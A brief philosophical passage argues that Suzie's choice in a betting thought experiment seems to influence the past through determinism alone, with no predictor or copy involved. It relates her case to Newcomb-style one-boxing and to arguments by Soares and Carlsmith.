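Even someone who thinks Suzie should take Bet 1 has to grant that her hand and the ancient state of the world will match. She therefore seems to influence the past, as one-boxers do, although her case involves no copy, simulation or predictor. Suzie hasn't made the mistake about "you" that Soares blamed for the apparent magic, because in her case the word can refer to only one thing. Here the appearance comes from determinism alone, because the past and the laws of nature allow only one choice, though she still makes it. The same is true of Carlsmith's program on Friday, and what he says about its Monday state would hold even if nobody had copied it.
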